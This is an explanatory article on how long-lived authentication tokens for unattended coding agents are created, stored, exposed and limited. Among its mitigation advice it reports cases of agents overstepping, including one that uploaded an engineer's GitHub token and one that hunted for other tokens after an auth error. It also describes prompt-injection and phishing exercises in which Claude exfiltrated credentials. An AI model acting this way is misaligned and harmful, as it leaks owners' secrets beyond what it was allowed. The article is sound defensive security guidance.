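# Long-lived authentication tokens for unattended AI agents: how they are made, exposed and limited

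## Why unattended agents carry credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, then uses the result to choose the next one, until it judges the task finished. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code do this on software projects. The model usually runs on its vendor's servers, which accept requests only from registered accounts, and the code is usually stored on a host such as GitHub, which accepts changes only from accounts with permission to make them. The agent therefore carries credentials, which are secrets it sends with its requests to prove which account it is using.

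When a developer is present, those credentials can expire often because the developer can log in again. An unattended run is an agent session that starts and finishes with no person present to log in or approve actions, so someone has to create its credentials beforehand, and they have to stay valid until the work is done. For a job that repeats every night, that often means a token that stays valid for months.

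Suppose a small team schedules a coding agent to run at two in the morning. A container (an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network) starts on a rented machine. The agent reads the issues (bug reports and requests) users have filed on the project's GitHub page since the night before. It fixes dependencies (the outside packages the project relies on), runs the tests, and opens a pull request (a proposed change) for a developer to review in the morning. The job holds one model credential to call the language model that drives the agent, and one GitHub token to read the issues, upload changes and open the pull request.

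### A login that needs a person

On first launch, Claude Code normally opens a browser window where the user signs in and approves access, as Anthropic's *Authentication* explains. A container running unattended has no browser and nobody to sign in. The login command is not available in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, in which a script passes the agent a task and collects the result. An earlier login by a developer works only until it expires. After that, every model request fails, and a background session makes no progress until someone signs in again.

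The browser step comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one program to use an account at another service without giving the program a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, describes the sequence. The program directs the person to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the service. The person signs in there and approves the program's access. The server returns a temporary code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The program then sends this token with each request to the service.

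Access tokens expire quickly, which limits the harm if one leaks. To spare the person a new login each time, the server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the program sends only to the authorization server to get the next access token. Once the refresh token expires, the person has to log in again. For scripts that create cloud sessions, Anthropic caps the time before a new login at 30 days from the initial one.

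OAuth also has a client credentials grant, which lets a program authenticate as itself with no person involved. The program still has to store a secret, either a password or a private key of its own. Vendors have instead offered tokens that someone creates in advance. Anthropic issues a one-year token for scripts and for continuous integration (CI), the automated workflows that build and test a code repository. Docker's *Run sandboxes in CI* prescribes a personal access token for the same situation.

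### What the token is, and what it opens

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Most of the trouble with these secrets follows from that property. A copy on a thief's laptop works as well as the original in the container, and nothing in the token itself lets the receiving server tell the two apart.

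An API key is a bearer secret too. A service issues it to an account or project for use by programs that call its API, and it usually stays valid until someone revokes it. That makes it easy to use in a script, which can keep sending the same string, but it also lets a thief keep using the key for as long as nobody notices the theft.

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a program that asks for read-only access and receives a token that cannot change anything. The service enforces the limit, so it holds regardless of what the agent attempts. The nightly job's agent would do the same work whether its GitHub token reached one repository or every repository its creator can edit.

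The two secrets in the container differ in what a thief gains. Anthropic's one-year token can only make model requests, so a thief can use it to run the model on the owner's subscription but not to read or change the project's code. (A general API key gives more access, since Anthropic's API also accepts file uploads.) The GitHub token is a service credential, meaning a credential for anything the agent uses other than its model. A thief could use it to expose private code or plant changes in software that other people install. A team has a fair chance of noticing a stolen model credential from an unusual bill, but a thief's use of a service credential may look like ordinary requests from the team's own account.

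### Why people leave the agent alone

People want to leave agents working unsupervised. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user on that setting can't start a large task and walk away. One user in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests after it stopped at 5 a.m.

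Evidence also suggests that having users watch the agent was of little value. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were capable of refusing. But a high approval rate alone proves little, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

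The August article provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a second model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

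Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier its default. The testers also worked in a practice environment rather than their own codebases, so 13.6% may understate what a developer would catch at work. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were the same at the fiftieth prompt as at the first. Many developers had already stopped using the prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

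If approval is weak, the operator can restrict what the agent can reach. The agent's commands can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a restricted process, a container or a virtual machine. Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel rather than sharing the host's. An egress allowlist limits which outside addresses the sandbox may contact. The nightly job needs the model vendor, GitHub and the sites that supply its packages, so the allowlist can block everything else.

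Anthropic's *Development containers* describes a reference container with a firewall that blocks all outbound traffic except to the domains that Claude Code and the development tools need. The container exists so that the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Docker also starts the agent in its sandboxes with permission prompts off by default, according to its guide *Claude Code*.

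When an action needs approval during an unattended run, Claude Code denies the action and continues. The team therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may do, using fixed rules, a classifier, or a container with approval prompts turned off.

Some of these jobs may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, since these may be less risky. For example, a plain script can raise a dependency's version number every night. The reason to use an agent is the rest of the job, such as working out what a user's bug report means or repairing code that an update broke.

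### Three sources of failure

An outsider can steer the agent, usually through prompt injection. The outsider hides instructions in content that the agent processes, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. The content might be a web page or a repository's README file. In the nightly job it might be an issue, which almost anyone can open on a public project.

Recent models resist this fairly well. Anthropic reports that in one benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. In a later evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running with the classifier on. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of how the newer models would resist an attacker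 who studies them. A job that reads strangers' text every night also gives a patient attacker many attempts.

The outsider can also work through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a plausible request to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explained that its model-level defenses check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction. The company concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, namely file restrictions that kept Claude from reading the credentials and network controls that kept it from sending them.

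Other failures involve no attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where an agent took initiative nobody had asked for. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens to try. If a container holds two secrets, a failed GitHub request could lead an agent to search for the other one.

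How often agents overstep depends heavily on the wording of the task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which researchers gave agents harmless tasks and counted unrequested actions. Claude Code's rate was 0.0% with an explicit statement of what the agent was authorized to do and 17.1% without one. Rashidi suggests that the agent was responding to the statement rather than working out the limits from the task itself. A team should include such a statement, but it is only an instruction to the model and doesn't change what the GitHub token permits.

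An attacker can also compromise the environment the agent runs in. A malicious package that the job installs runs its own code in the container and can read any secret within its reach, regardless of the model's output. Anthropic warns that when permission prompts are off, its development container does not stop a malicious project from taking anything accessible inside, including Claude Code's own credentials. Flaws in the agent software can also expose credentials. Rashidi cites one in Claude Code that let a malicious repository extract API keys before the user had confirmed trust in it; Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65. A 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used component for running containers, let a crafted container reach the host machine's files until runc's maintainers patched it.

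Anthropic divides threats slightly differently, into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers, and puts prompt injection in the same category as conventional attacks on the agent's software. Separating these two kinds of attack is more useful for credentials, because a model that resists injection protects the GitHub token from malicious instructions in an issue but not from malicious code in a package.

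### How an agent differs from a program with a password

Ordinary programs have long held secrets. A backup script with a database password runs every night with nobody present, and few people find this alarming. A reviewer can read the script's code and list the requests it will make with the password. Anthropic notes in its deployment guidance that conventional software follows predetermined paths, while an agent generates its actions as it goes, and the content it processes can influence them. A reviewer therefore can't list the agent's commands before it runs, so a plan has to allow for every action that the GitHub token's scope permits.

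An allowlist narrows this less than one might expect. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own API, which it needed to function. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key could make the agent upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account, with every request going to an approved address. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting requests that carried any credential other than the session's own, and now advises treating each allowed domain as a grant of every function available there. By that standard, allowing a nightly job to contact GitHub also grants it GitHub's publishing functions.

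Agents share some of these risks with ordinary software and with people. A malicious package can steal credentials from a backup script as easily as from an agent, and Anthropic says of its phishing exercise that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. Much of the protection is therefore conventional. If a credential never enters the sandbox (a proxy outside can add it to requests), no hostile issue, overeager agent or malicious package can copy it out. They may still be able to misuse the access while the job runs, so the credential's scope still matters.

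## How a long-lived token is created and kept valid

Before the nightly job can first run, somebody has to log in and obtain a model credential for it. Vendors differ in how often that person has to log in again and in whose identity the credential carries.

### Claude Code's one-year token

A developer creates this token by running `claude setup-token` on a machine with a browser, which opens the same approval page as an ordinary login. After the developer approves, the command prints the token in the terminal but doesn't save it, so a developer who forgets to copy it has to run the command again. The team then supplies the token to the container in the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN` (a named value that programs can read). Anthropic offers this only to paying subscribers, and the job uses that subscription.

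The token can only make model requests, so a thief could not use it for Remote Control, which lets a user steer a running session from another device. Nor could a thief use it to fetch connectors, which link to outside services and which a user sets up on claude.ai. The limit does little to restrain the agent itself, because any tools the team configures inside the container still work.

A forgotten API key can override the token without anyone noticing. Claude Code checks for credentials in a fixed order, and an API key ranks above the one-year token. In an interactive session the user has to approve the key once, but in non-interactive mode Claude Code always uses a key if there is one. The nightly job would keep running, but its cost would move from the subscription to the API bill. If the key belonged to a disabled organization, the job could fail even though its one-year token was still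 valid. Claude Code also has a "bare" mode that ignores the one-year token, so a script in that mode needs an API key or a helper script that returns one.

Domino, which runs a platform where teams start many separate workspaces, tells customers that the token lasts roughly a year and refreshes itself. Anthropic also describes a one-year token but mentions no refresh, so a team should plan for the job to fail after about a year. Claude Code warns users at startup when an ordinary login has three days left, but nobody is there to read a warning in an unattended run.

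It may also be hard to tell which token to revoke. SynapseAI's *OAuth token management* reproduces a user's complaint that claude.ai listed every one of these tokens as "Claude Code", with only a rough connection time to distinguish them. This is one user's account, and Anthropic may have changed the page since. If the complaint still holds, a developer who has made a separate token for each of five jobs may have to revoke all five if one leaks.

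### Codex access tokens

On ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans, a workspace member with the right permission can create a token for unattended jobs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI calls it an access token, although it can last months longer than the usual OAuth access token.

According to OpenAI's *Access tokens*, the member names the token after its job, chooses an expiry date and copies the token immediately, because they cannot view it again. The shortest custom lifetime is one day. OpenAI recommends 7, 30, 60 or 90 days but also offers "No expiration", and tells anyone who picks that option to replace the token on a regular schedule.

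The token represents the member who created it. Runs use that person's Codex access and appear in the workspace's records, and anyone who steals the token can start runs as that person. OpenAI warns against sharing one person's token across unrelated teams because it is then hard to tell from the records who ran what.

A personal token also ties the job to one person's employment. OpenAI does not say what happens to a Codex access token when its creator leaves. *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, an OpenAI article, warns that an Admin key, a different credential used to manage a workspace, can stop working once its creator's account is deactivated. The same article mentions Codex tokens that belong to service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. Such a token suits a nightly job better than a personal one.

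Members can revoke the tokens they created, while workspace owners and administrators can revoke anyone's. Codex checks the token when a run starts, and OpenAI states only that a revoked or expired token cannot start new runs. Revoking a stolen token may therefore not stop runs that are already under way.

To keep nightly runs from being interrupted, OpenAI tells teams to create a new token, substitute it for the old one, and run a quick test before revoking the old one. Both tokens are valid for a short time. If a team revokes the old token before testing the new one, it may not discover that it copied the new token wrongly until the nightly run fails.

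### Logging in once and keeping the login alive

A device-code login lets a developer log in on a machine that has no browser. The developer starts the login in the machine's terminal, opens a link on a laptop or phone, signs in, and enters a one-time code. The program on the machine then receives its tokens. OpenAI offers this for Codex as a beta feature, which the user or a workspace administrator must first switch on. GitHub also uses a one-time code for its coding agent, and the user may have to authorize access to each organization that requires single sign-on.

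Device-code login doesn't require a browser on the machine, but it still needs a person to log in. It suits a server that keeps its files between jobs. If a nightly job starts a fresh container each time, someone would have to enter a code every night.

OpenAI's fallback is to log in on a laptop and copy the resulting file, `auth.json`, to the other machine. The file contains an access token, a refresh token and the date of the last refresh. It keeps working only if the refreshed version is saved from one run to the next. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* explains this in detail.

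At the start of a run, Codex reads the file. If the last refresh was more than about eight days ago, Codex uses the refresh token to get new tokens and writes them back to the file with the new date. It also refreshes and tries again if the server rejects a request as unauthorized. Any ordinary run can do this, so a nightly job keeps its own login fresh. If real jobs are rare, OpenAI suggests a small weekly run that prompts the model for a one-word reply. Under the eight-day rule, such a run would refresh the login only every second week, because the tokens are only seven days old at the first weekly run after a refresh.

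On a machine that disappears after each job, the team has to restore the token file from secure storage, run Codex, and save the updated file. OpenAI's sample workflow saves the file even when the Codex step fails, which is sensible because Codex may have refreshed the tokens before the failure. On a permanent machine, the risk is that a setup script will copy the original file back every night, overwriting the refreshed tokens with old ones.

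Two jobs can't safely share the file. Suppose the team splits its nightly work between two containers and gives each a copy. On the ninth or tenth night, both copies are stale. The first container to refresh gets a new refresh token, and the old one can stop working. If it does, the server refuses the second container's token, and that job stops until a developer logs in again. OpenAI therefore allows one copy per machine, or per series of jobs that run one after another.

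A job that uses a fixed key only needs to read it from storage, but a job that saves `auth.json` also needs permission to change a stored secret. OpenAI rules the method out for public and open-source repositories and does not guarantee that a session will last indefinitely.

### API keys

An API key needs no upkeep of this kind. A developer creates it on the vendor's website, sometimes with an expiry date, and the job can use it from then on. OpenAI's guide to maintaining `auth.json` opens by advising most readers to use a key instead: "The right way to authenticate automation is with an API key." OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* recommends keys because they are simpler to provision and rotate. It reserves account logins for jobs that have to run as a Codex user, for example because they need the usage limits of a ChatGPT plan.

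The choice also affects what the team pays, which features it gets and how long OpenAI keeps its data. With a key, the team pays API prices for the text the model reads and writes. It doesn't get Codex's cloud features, such as code reviews on GitHub, and OpenAI has made key users wait longer for some new models. A job that uses a ChatGPT login follows the workspace's data retention rules, while a job that uses a key follows those of the company's API account. A team that has negotiated strict retention terms for one of the two should check which one its nightly job uses.

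Anthropic seems to favor keyless logins for people working at a terminal. When a developer signs in to the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers, Claude Code recommends logging in without a key and labels key creation "legacy". Claude Code refreshes the keyless login automatically, but if a refresh fails, an unattended job has the same problem as with any other expired login.

### GitHub Copilot

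Copilot CLI is GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. For containers and CI, a user can create a fine-grained personal access token, whose permissions are chosen individually, and give it the "Copilot Requests" permission. According to GitHub's *Authentication errors*, the token must belong to a personal account. The job acts as that user, uses that user's allowance, and can call only the models that the user's license allows. GitHub warns that this creates operational and security risks for organizations that run automations at scale.

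According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, Copilot CLI checks three environment variables for its token, in order: `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN`, `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If the team moved its nightly job to Copilot and the job also needed GitHub access for its ordinary work, the team could, for convenience, put one token in `GH_TOKEN` with permission both to call the model and to change the repository. One leak would then expose both kinds of access. The team can keep the model credential separate by putting it in `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN`, which Copilot CLI checks first.

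Since July 2026, some jobs have needed no stored model credential. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, gives each job a built-in token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and Copilot CLI can now authenticate with it (GitHub, 2026). The workflow has to request one extra permission, an administrator has to allow the feature, and GitHub bills the organization that owns the repository. The nightly team runs its container on a rented machine, so it would have to move the job into GitHub Actions to use this token. OpenAI's *Manage Codex workload identity with the Admin API* describes a similar feature, still in testing, in which a platform confirms the job's identity and OpenAI issues a token that lasts between one minute and one hour.

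### Lifetime and scope compared

| Credential | Lifetime | What it can do | Whose identity | How to revoke it | Can parallel sandboxes share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude `setup-token` | One year | Model requests only | The subscriber who approved it | On claude.ai, where a user reports that entries look alike | Yes |
| Codex access token | One day to no expiry | Codex runs | Its creator, or a service account | In the ChatGPT admin console | Yes, though OpenAI wants a specific owner for each workflow |
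| Copied `auth.json` | Until a refresh fails; Codex refreshes after about eight days | Codex runs under a ChatGPT login | The user who logged in | Revoke the login; the job then needs a new one | No |
| API key | Until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date | Requests to the vendor's API, often beyond model calls | An account or project | On the vendor's website | Yes |
| Copilot personal access token | Until its expiry date or revocation | Copilot requests, plus any permission its creator adds | The user who created it | On GitHub | Yes |
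| Built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN` | One job | What the workflow's permissions allow | The workflow, at the organization's expense | It expires with the job | No need, since each job gets its own |

Anthropic lets a token last longer if it can do less. The one-year token can only be used for model requests. Starting a cloud session from a script requires a different permission, and any login with that permission expires after 30 days, even if the job keeps refreshing its tokens. A team can store the refresh token and use it on a temporary machine without a browser, but a person still has to log in about twelve times a year. Anthropic does not accept API keys for starting cloud sessions or offer a long-lived CI token for it.

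Anthropic does not explain the cap, but the harm a thief could do with each credential suggests a reason. Someone who steals the one-year token can run the model at the owner's expense. A thief with permission to use cloud sessions could start an agent on a machine with access to code, or send new instructions to a session already in progress. In Anthropic's self-hosted version, the customer runs that machine, which has the customer's own tools on it. It is reasonable for such a credential to expire sooner, even if that means logging in every month.

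The same reasoning applies to the long-lived secret that each self-hosted environment has in Anthropic's system. This secret lets a machine register to receive sessions but cannot be used to create them. Its scope is narrow, but a thief who used it to register their own machine might be sent some of the team's work.

Other long-lived credentials can have broad permissions. An Anthropic API key can do more than the one-year token and can stay valid for longer. OpenAI's Admin keys can manage a workspace's users and, if an owner allows it, read their conversations. The form an owner uses to create one may default to all permissions and no expiry date, and OpenAI advises checking both settings. A long lifetime therefore doesn't show that a vendor considers a token harmless, so a team has to check each token's scope separately.

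### What an administrator can enforce

A company may want its developers to use Claude only through its own account, where its billing and data rules apply. An administrator can set `forceLoginOrgUUID` on company-managed machines, which makes Claude Code reject a claude.ai login from any other organization. The `setup-token` command enforces only the type of login, not this setting, so a developer on a company laptop can create a one-year token under a different organization.

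As a second check, Claude Code on a managed machine refuses to start with a claude.ai credential from an organization the administrator hasn't listed. But a developer can use the token elsewhere, and Claude Code doesn't make this check in a container built without the company's settings. The nightly job could then send company code through a developer's personal subscription for a year. The administrator should install the same settings in the container image. Those settings also block API keys supplied through environment variables, because Claude Code can't verify which organization a key belongs to.

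Codex has a comparable setting that restricts ChatGPT logins to one workspace, and it logs out users whose credentials don't match. OpenAI also restricts the creation of access tokens on its own servers, which is harder to avoid because a member without permission cannot create a token on any machine.

According to a later version of *Access tokens*, OpenAI lets owners and administrators set the longest expiry that members can choose. The French model developer Mistral has an equivalent limit for its API keys and checks it on the server however the user creates the key, according to Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*. Both limits apply only to new credentials. If a company sets a 90-day maximum today, a token created last year with no expiry date stays valid. Someone has to revoke the old tokens by hand, which is easier at OpenAI because the workspace list shows who created each token.

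### The case for long-lived tokens

Security guidance usually favors short lifetimes, but one good reason to choose a long-lived token is that a fixed string has nothing to refresh, so two jobs can't invalidate each other's copy. This matters more as a team runs more sandboxes in parallel. Domino tells its customers that a single Claude token works in all of their workspaces at the same time. Customers only have to set an environment variable for Claude Code and Copilot, while for Codex they also need a startup script to recreate the login file.

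Reliability is the other main reason. If a login expires at midnight, a job scheduled for 2 a.m. can't run, and the team may not find out until morning. Login systems can also fail while the models keep working. On July 21, 2026, some users could not sign in to ChatGPT, OpenAI's API platform or Codex during two periods of about 22 and 10 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). The outage did not directly affect API requests, so a job with an API key would probably have run normally, while one that needed a new login could have failed.

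Half an hour of trouble is weak evidence, though, and long-lived tokens have outages too. OpenAI's *Users may encounter issues using access token with Codex* (2026) records a problem on June 25 that took at least three more hours to resolve after OpenAI applied a fix. Replacing a token can also fail. In the forum thread *Unable to Create Codex CLI Access Tokens*, an administrator wrote that OpenAI had temporarily disabled token creation, and that the page still showed it as disabled after OpenAI restored it. Others in the thread had the same problem. A team that replaces its token every seven days is much more likely to need a new one during such a period than a team that does so every 90 days.

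A long-lived token can also save money, because a team that already pays for a subscription can run its nightly job on it, within the plan's limits, instead of paying separately for each request. For a small team, this may be reason enough to use one. But these tokens usually belong to a person, and the job may stop if that person's plan lapses. Colleagues who use the same account also compete with the job for the usage the plan allows.

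This conflicts with OpenAI's advice less than it first appears. An API key is also a long-lived secret, and OpenAI recommends it because it is easy to use, which is also why people choose subscription tokens. Following the advice mainly changes who owns the credential and who pays, and it does not protect against theft.

For the nightly job, the better choice depends on the vendor. With Claude, the one-year token is a sound option if the team has a subscription, because the token can do less than an API key. With Codex, an API key is the better starting point, or a service-account token if the team needs its ChatGPT workspace. If the team uses an access token, a 90-day lifetime is a fair compromise and requires about four replacements a year. Making each replacement a week early leaves time to try again if token creation is unavailable that day.

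## How the token reaches the sandbox and who can read it there

The team has to get its two tokens into a container that starts fresh every night. It can set environment variables, write a file, mount a directory that already holds the tokens, use a CI system's secret store, or have a script fetch a token on demand. All of these methods usually leave the real token somewhere inside the container, because a program has to hold a bearer token to send it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can access the files and credentials available to its environment.

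### Environment variables

A program receives its environment variables from the operating system when it starts. The nightly job's start script would set `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN` and `GH_TOKEN`, then launch Claude Code. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, reads its token from `GH_TOKEN`, so it needs no other configuration.

When a process (a running program) starts another, it normally passes on a copy of all its environment variables. Claude Code starts a shell to run a command, the shell may start a package installer, and the installer may run a script that came with a package. By default, that script has both tokens, although it needs neither.

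Removing a variable from the script's environment still leaves it in Claude Code's own process. Linux lists each process's starting environment variables in a file under `/proc`, a directory of information about running processes, and other processes run by the same user can often read that file. Everything in a typical agent container runs as one user, so the script can often still read the variable.

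The copies in memory disappear when the run ends, but the token stays wherever the start script read it from, such as a shell profile or the container's saved configuration. Anyone who controls Docker on the machine can display that configuration.

### Credential files and mode 0600

On Linux, Claude Code stores an ordinary login in `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, and OpenAI's sample workflow writes Codex's `auth.json` to the machine that runs the job. Both files have mode 0600, which means only the file's owner and the administrator can read or change them.

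On a shared server, owner-only file permissions keep a colleague's account from reading the token. They don't stop the agent, its commands or any malicious package it installs, because these all run as the file's owner and the operating system grants access by user.

A keychain protects a login better than a file does because it encrypts secrets and controls access per application, but unattended machines often can't use one. On a Mac, Claude Code falls back to a 0600 file if the keychain is locked, which Anthropic says is typical over SSH. Docker's sandbox tool does the same on Linux servers without a keychain and, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*, shows the user a message that the secret is "protected by file permissions rather than a password". OpenAI tells teams to switch from the keychain to a file before copying a Codex login to another machine.

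Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can read most of the disk, including credential files, unless the team lists the files to block. Anthropic provides no built-in list. Claude's file-reading tool runs outside this sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so blocking a file from both shell commands and the tool takes two settings.

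*Secure agent setup*, from the Apache Software Foundation's Magpie project, restricts access to credentials in two ways. One rule stops Claude's file tool from reading the `gh` configuration, and another hides the home directory from sandboxed commands. On Linux, a command that tries to open a hidden credential file gets a file-not-found error.

A file also outlasts the process that used it. On a permanent machine, `auth.json` must stay on disk between jobs to keep the login fresh, so an intruder could take it even when no agent is running. On a disposable machine, the file is deleted with the disk, and the lasting copy is in whatever secure storage the job restored it from.

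### Mounted directories

Mounting makes a directory from the host machine visible inside a container. A team can also mount a volume, which is storage that survives when the container is rebuilt. Anthropic supports keeping a Claude Code login in a volume so developers don't have to log in again after each rebuild. Every later container that mounts the volume also gets the login, even if it was built for a different project.

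Mounting a developer's whole home directory is much riskier. It may hold SSH keys, cloud credentials, package registry tokens and a GitHub login with access to every repository the developer can edit, so a job meant to have two credentials could end up with a dozen. A read-only mount doesn't protect them, because stealing a credential only requires reading it. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and suggests copying in just the source files the agent needs.

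Instead of mounting SSH key files, Docker's sandboxes can forward requests to an SSH agent, a program on the host that holds private keys and signs with them. A process in the sandbox can request a signature but can't copy the key, so its access ends with the sandbox. By contrast, Anthropic says that mounting Docker's control socket effectively gives the sandbox access to the host, and therefore to any credential stored there.

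### CI secret stores and log masking

GitHub Actions encrypts stored secrets and gives one to a job only if the workflow file references it. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, the workflow has to pass the secret on as an input or an environment variable. Once the job starts, the token is therefore about as exposed as any other variable. The store still keeps the token out of the repository and lets an organization choose which repositories can use it. GitHub can also withhold some secrets until a reviewer approves the job, but a job scheduled overnight would then have to wait until a reviewer was available.

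The CI runner, the machine that executes the job, also masks secrets by removing their values from the log. According to GitHub, it searches for exact matches and common encodings such as Base64. GitHub doesn't guarantee that this masks every secret, since a program can transform a value in many other ways before printing it. The runner can mask only secrets that the current job uses.

GitHub also recognizes some kinds of token by their format, even if nobody has stored them as secrets. The list in GitHub's *Secrets reference* includes GitHub's own tokens and those of the package registry npm, but not Anthropic or OpenAI keys. A team should store these keys as secrets or register them with GitHub's masking command.

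Masking works poorly on Codex's `auth.json` because the file holds several tokens as structured data. GitHub advises against storing structured data as a secret. SonarSource, which makes code analysis tools, explains that once a workflow parses such data, GitHub no longer recognizes the individual values as secrets. Codex may also refresh its tokens during the run. GitHub has never stored the new tokens, so the runner would mask them only if they matched a known format.

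Masking applies only to the workflow log, so a secret can still appear in what the agent writes in a pull request or sends to an outside server. The nightly job runs on a rented machine, so its logs have no masking unless the team adds it. If a secret appears in a log, GitHub advises deleting the log and replacing the secret. The team should replace the secret first, because someone may already have copied it.

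### Helper scripts

Claude Code's `apiKeyHelper` setting names a script that prints a credential. Claude Code runs the script and, according to Anthropic, sends the output in the headers of its model requests. The script might get the key from a vault, a server that stores secrets and controls who can fetch them. The key then stays in Claude Code's memory and doesn't need to be stored in an environment variable or a file. Claude Code can rerun the script at a set interval, so a long job can use a key that expires before the job ends.

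The helper script has to authenticate to the vault, often with another stored secret. An agent that can read that secret or run the script can get the key. Claude Code runs the helper outside its command sandbox, so the team can turn on the sandbox and hide the secret from the agent's commands without breaking the helper. The team also needs a rule that stops Claude's file tool from accessing the secret. Without these restrictions, a helper protects the key little better than a variable does, except that the key expires sooner.

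If the helper script returns an error or prints nothing, Claude Code's requests fail within three attempts, so a vault outage at night would stop the job. Docker's version of the helper runs the command on the host, outside the sandbox, and keeps the result for 55 minutes by default. The host therefore doesn't have to contact the vault for every request, and a short outage may not affect the job.

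### Which credential the tool uses

Anthropic lists the full order in which Claude Code chooses when a container holds several model credentials:

1. A cloud provider's credentials, if a variable selects that provider
2. `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`, which is meant for gateways and proxies
3. `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`
4. The output of `apiKeyHelper`
5. `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN`, the one-year token
6. Anthropic profiles and federation credentials (some profiles rank last)
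7. A login stored by the `/login` command

The one-year token ranks fifth, so a leftover helper script or a forgotten API key can silently override it. A start script can prevent both by clearing the higher-ranking variables and stopping if it finds an unexpected helper script.

The order determines which credential Claude Code sends, but a thief can take every credential present. For example, Anthropic's cloud sessions always use the subscription for model requests, even if an API key is set in the environment. Any command the agent runs can still read that key.

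If two GitHub secrets have the same name, the one set for the repository overrides the one set for the organization, so an administrator could replace a leaked token at the organization level while one repository keeps using an old copy. Docker gives a stored secret priority over other sources for the same service.

### Accidental copies

A token typed into a command can end up in the shell's history file, and other processes can see it in the process list while the command runs. Docker warns about both risks for one of its own options that takes a secret on the command line. Anthropic's CI example sends an administrator's token to `curl`, a program that makes web requests, through standard input, which keeps the token out of the argument list and the build log. This needs `curl` 7.55 or later, since older versions send the request without the token.

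Container images can also keep secrets that a developer thought were deleted. An image consists of layers, each recording the changes from one build step. If one step copies in a token and the next deletes it, the earlier layer still contains the token, and anyone who can download the image can recover it. OpenAI tells developers not to put keys in images, source code or logs. The nightly team should instead supply its tokens when the container starts.

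With an agent, a token can also get into the model's context, the text the model works from. If the agent lists its environment variables while debugging a failed test, Claude Code sends the output to the model. By default it sends up to 30,000 characters from each command, enough for a full list of variables. The token is then on the vendor's servers and in the session transcript, and the model may repeat it in a file or a pull request.

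Claude Code normally saves transcripts to disk. Anthropic provides a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY`, that turns this off for short-lived scripted sessions. If the team used it, they would lose a record that could help them investigate a leak, and the text already sent to the model would be unaffected. For the nightly job, it may be better to keep transcripts in restricted storage and treat them as secrets.

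### Removing variables from child processes

Scrubbing means removing credentials from the environment before the agent's program starts another process. When the team sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1, Claude Code does this for shell commands and other processes it starts. It recognizes credentials by a variable's name or value.

Scrubbing removes the model credential but leaves GitHub tokens in place, which is convenient because Git and `gh` may need them. In the nightly job, however, the GitHub token is the more dangerous of the two. The team can add `GH_TOKEN` to the sandbox's own list of variables to remove, but then sandboxed commands can't use it to upload changes or open the pull request.

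*Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a default filter in Codex that also removes variables, in this case any with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name, before applying the user's own rules. That filter would miss a database password stored in `DATABASE_URL`. Users can also list the only variables to keep, which is safer because it removes secrets with unexpected names. The filter does not stop Codex from opening a `.env` file, where developers often keep secrets, and reading its contents into the model's context (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*).

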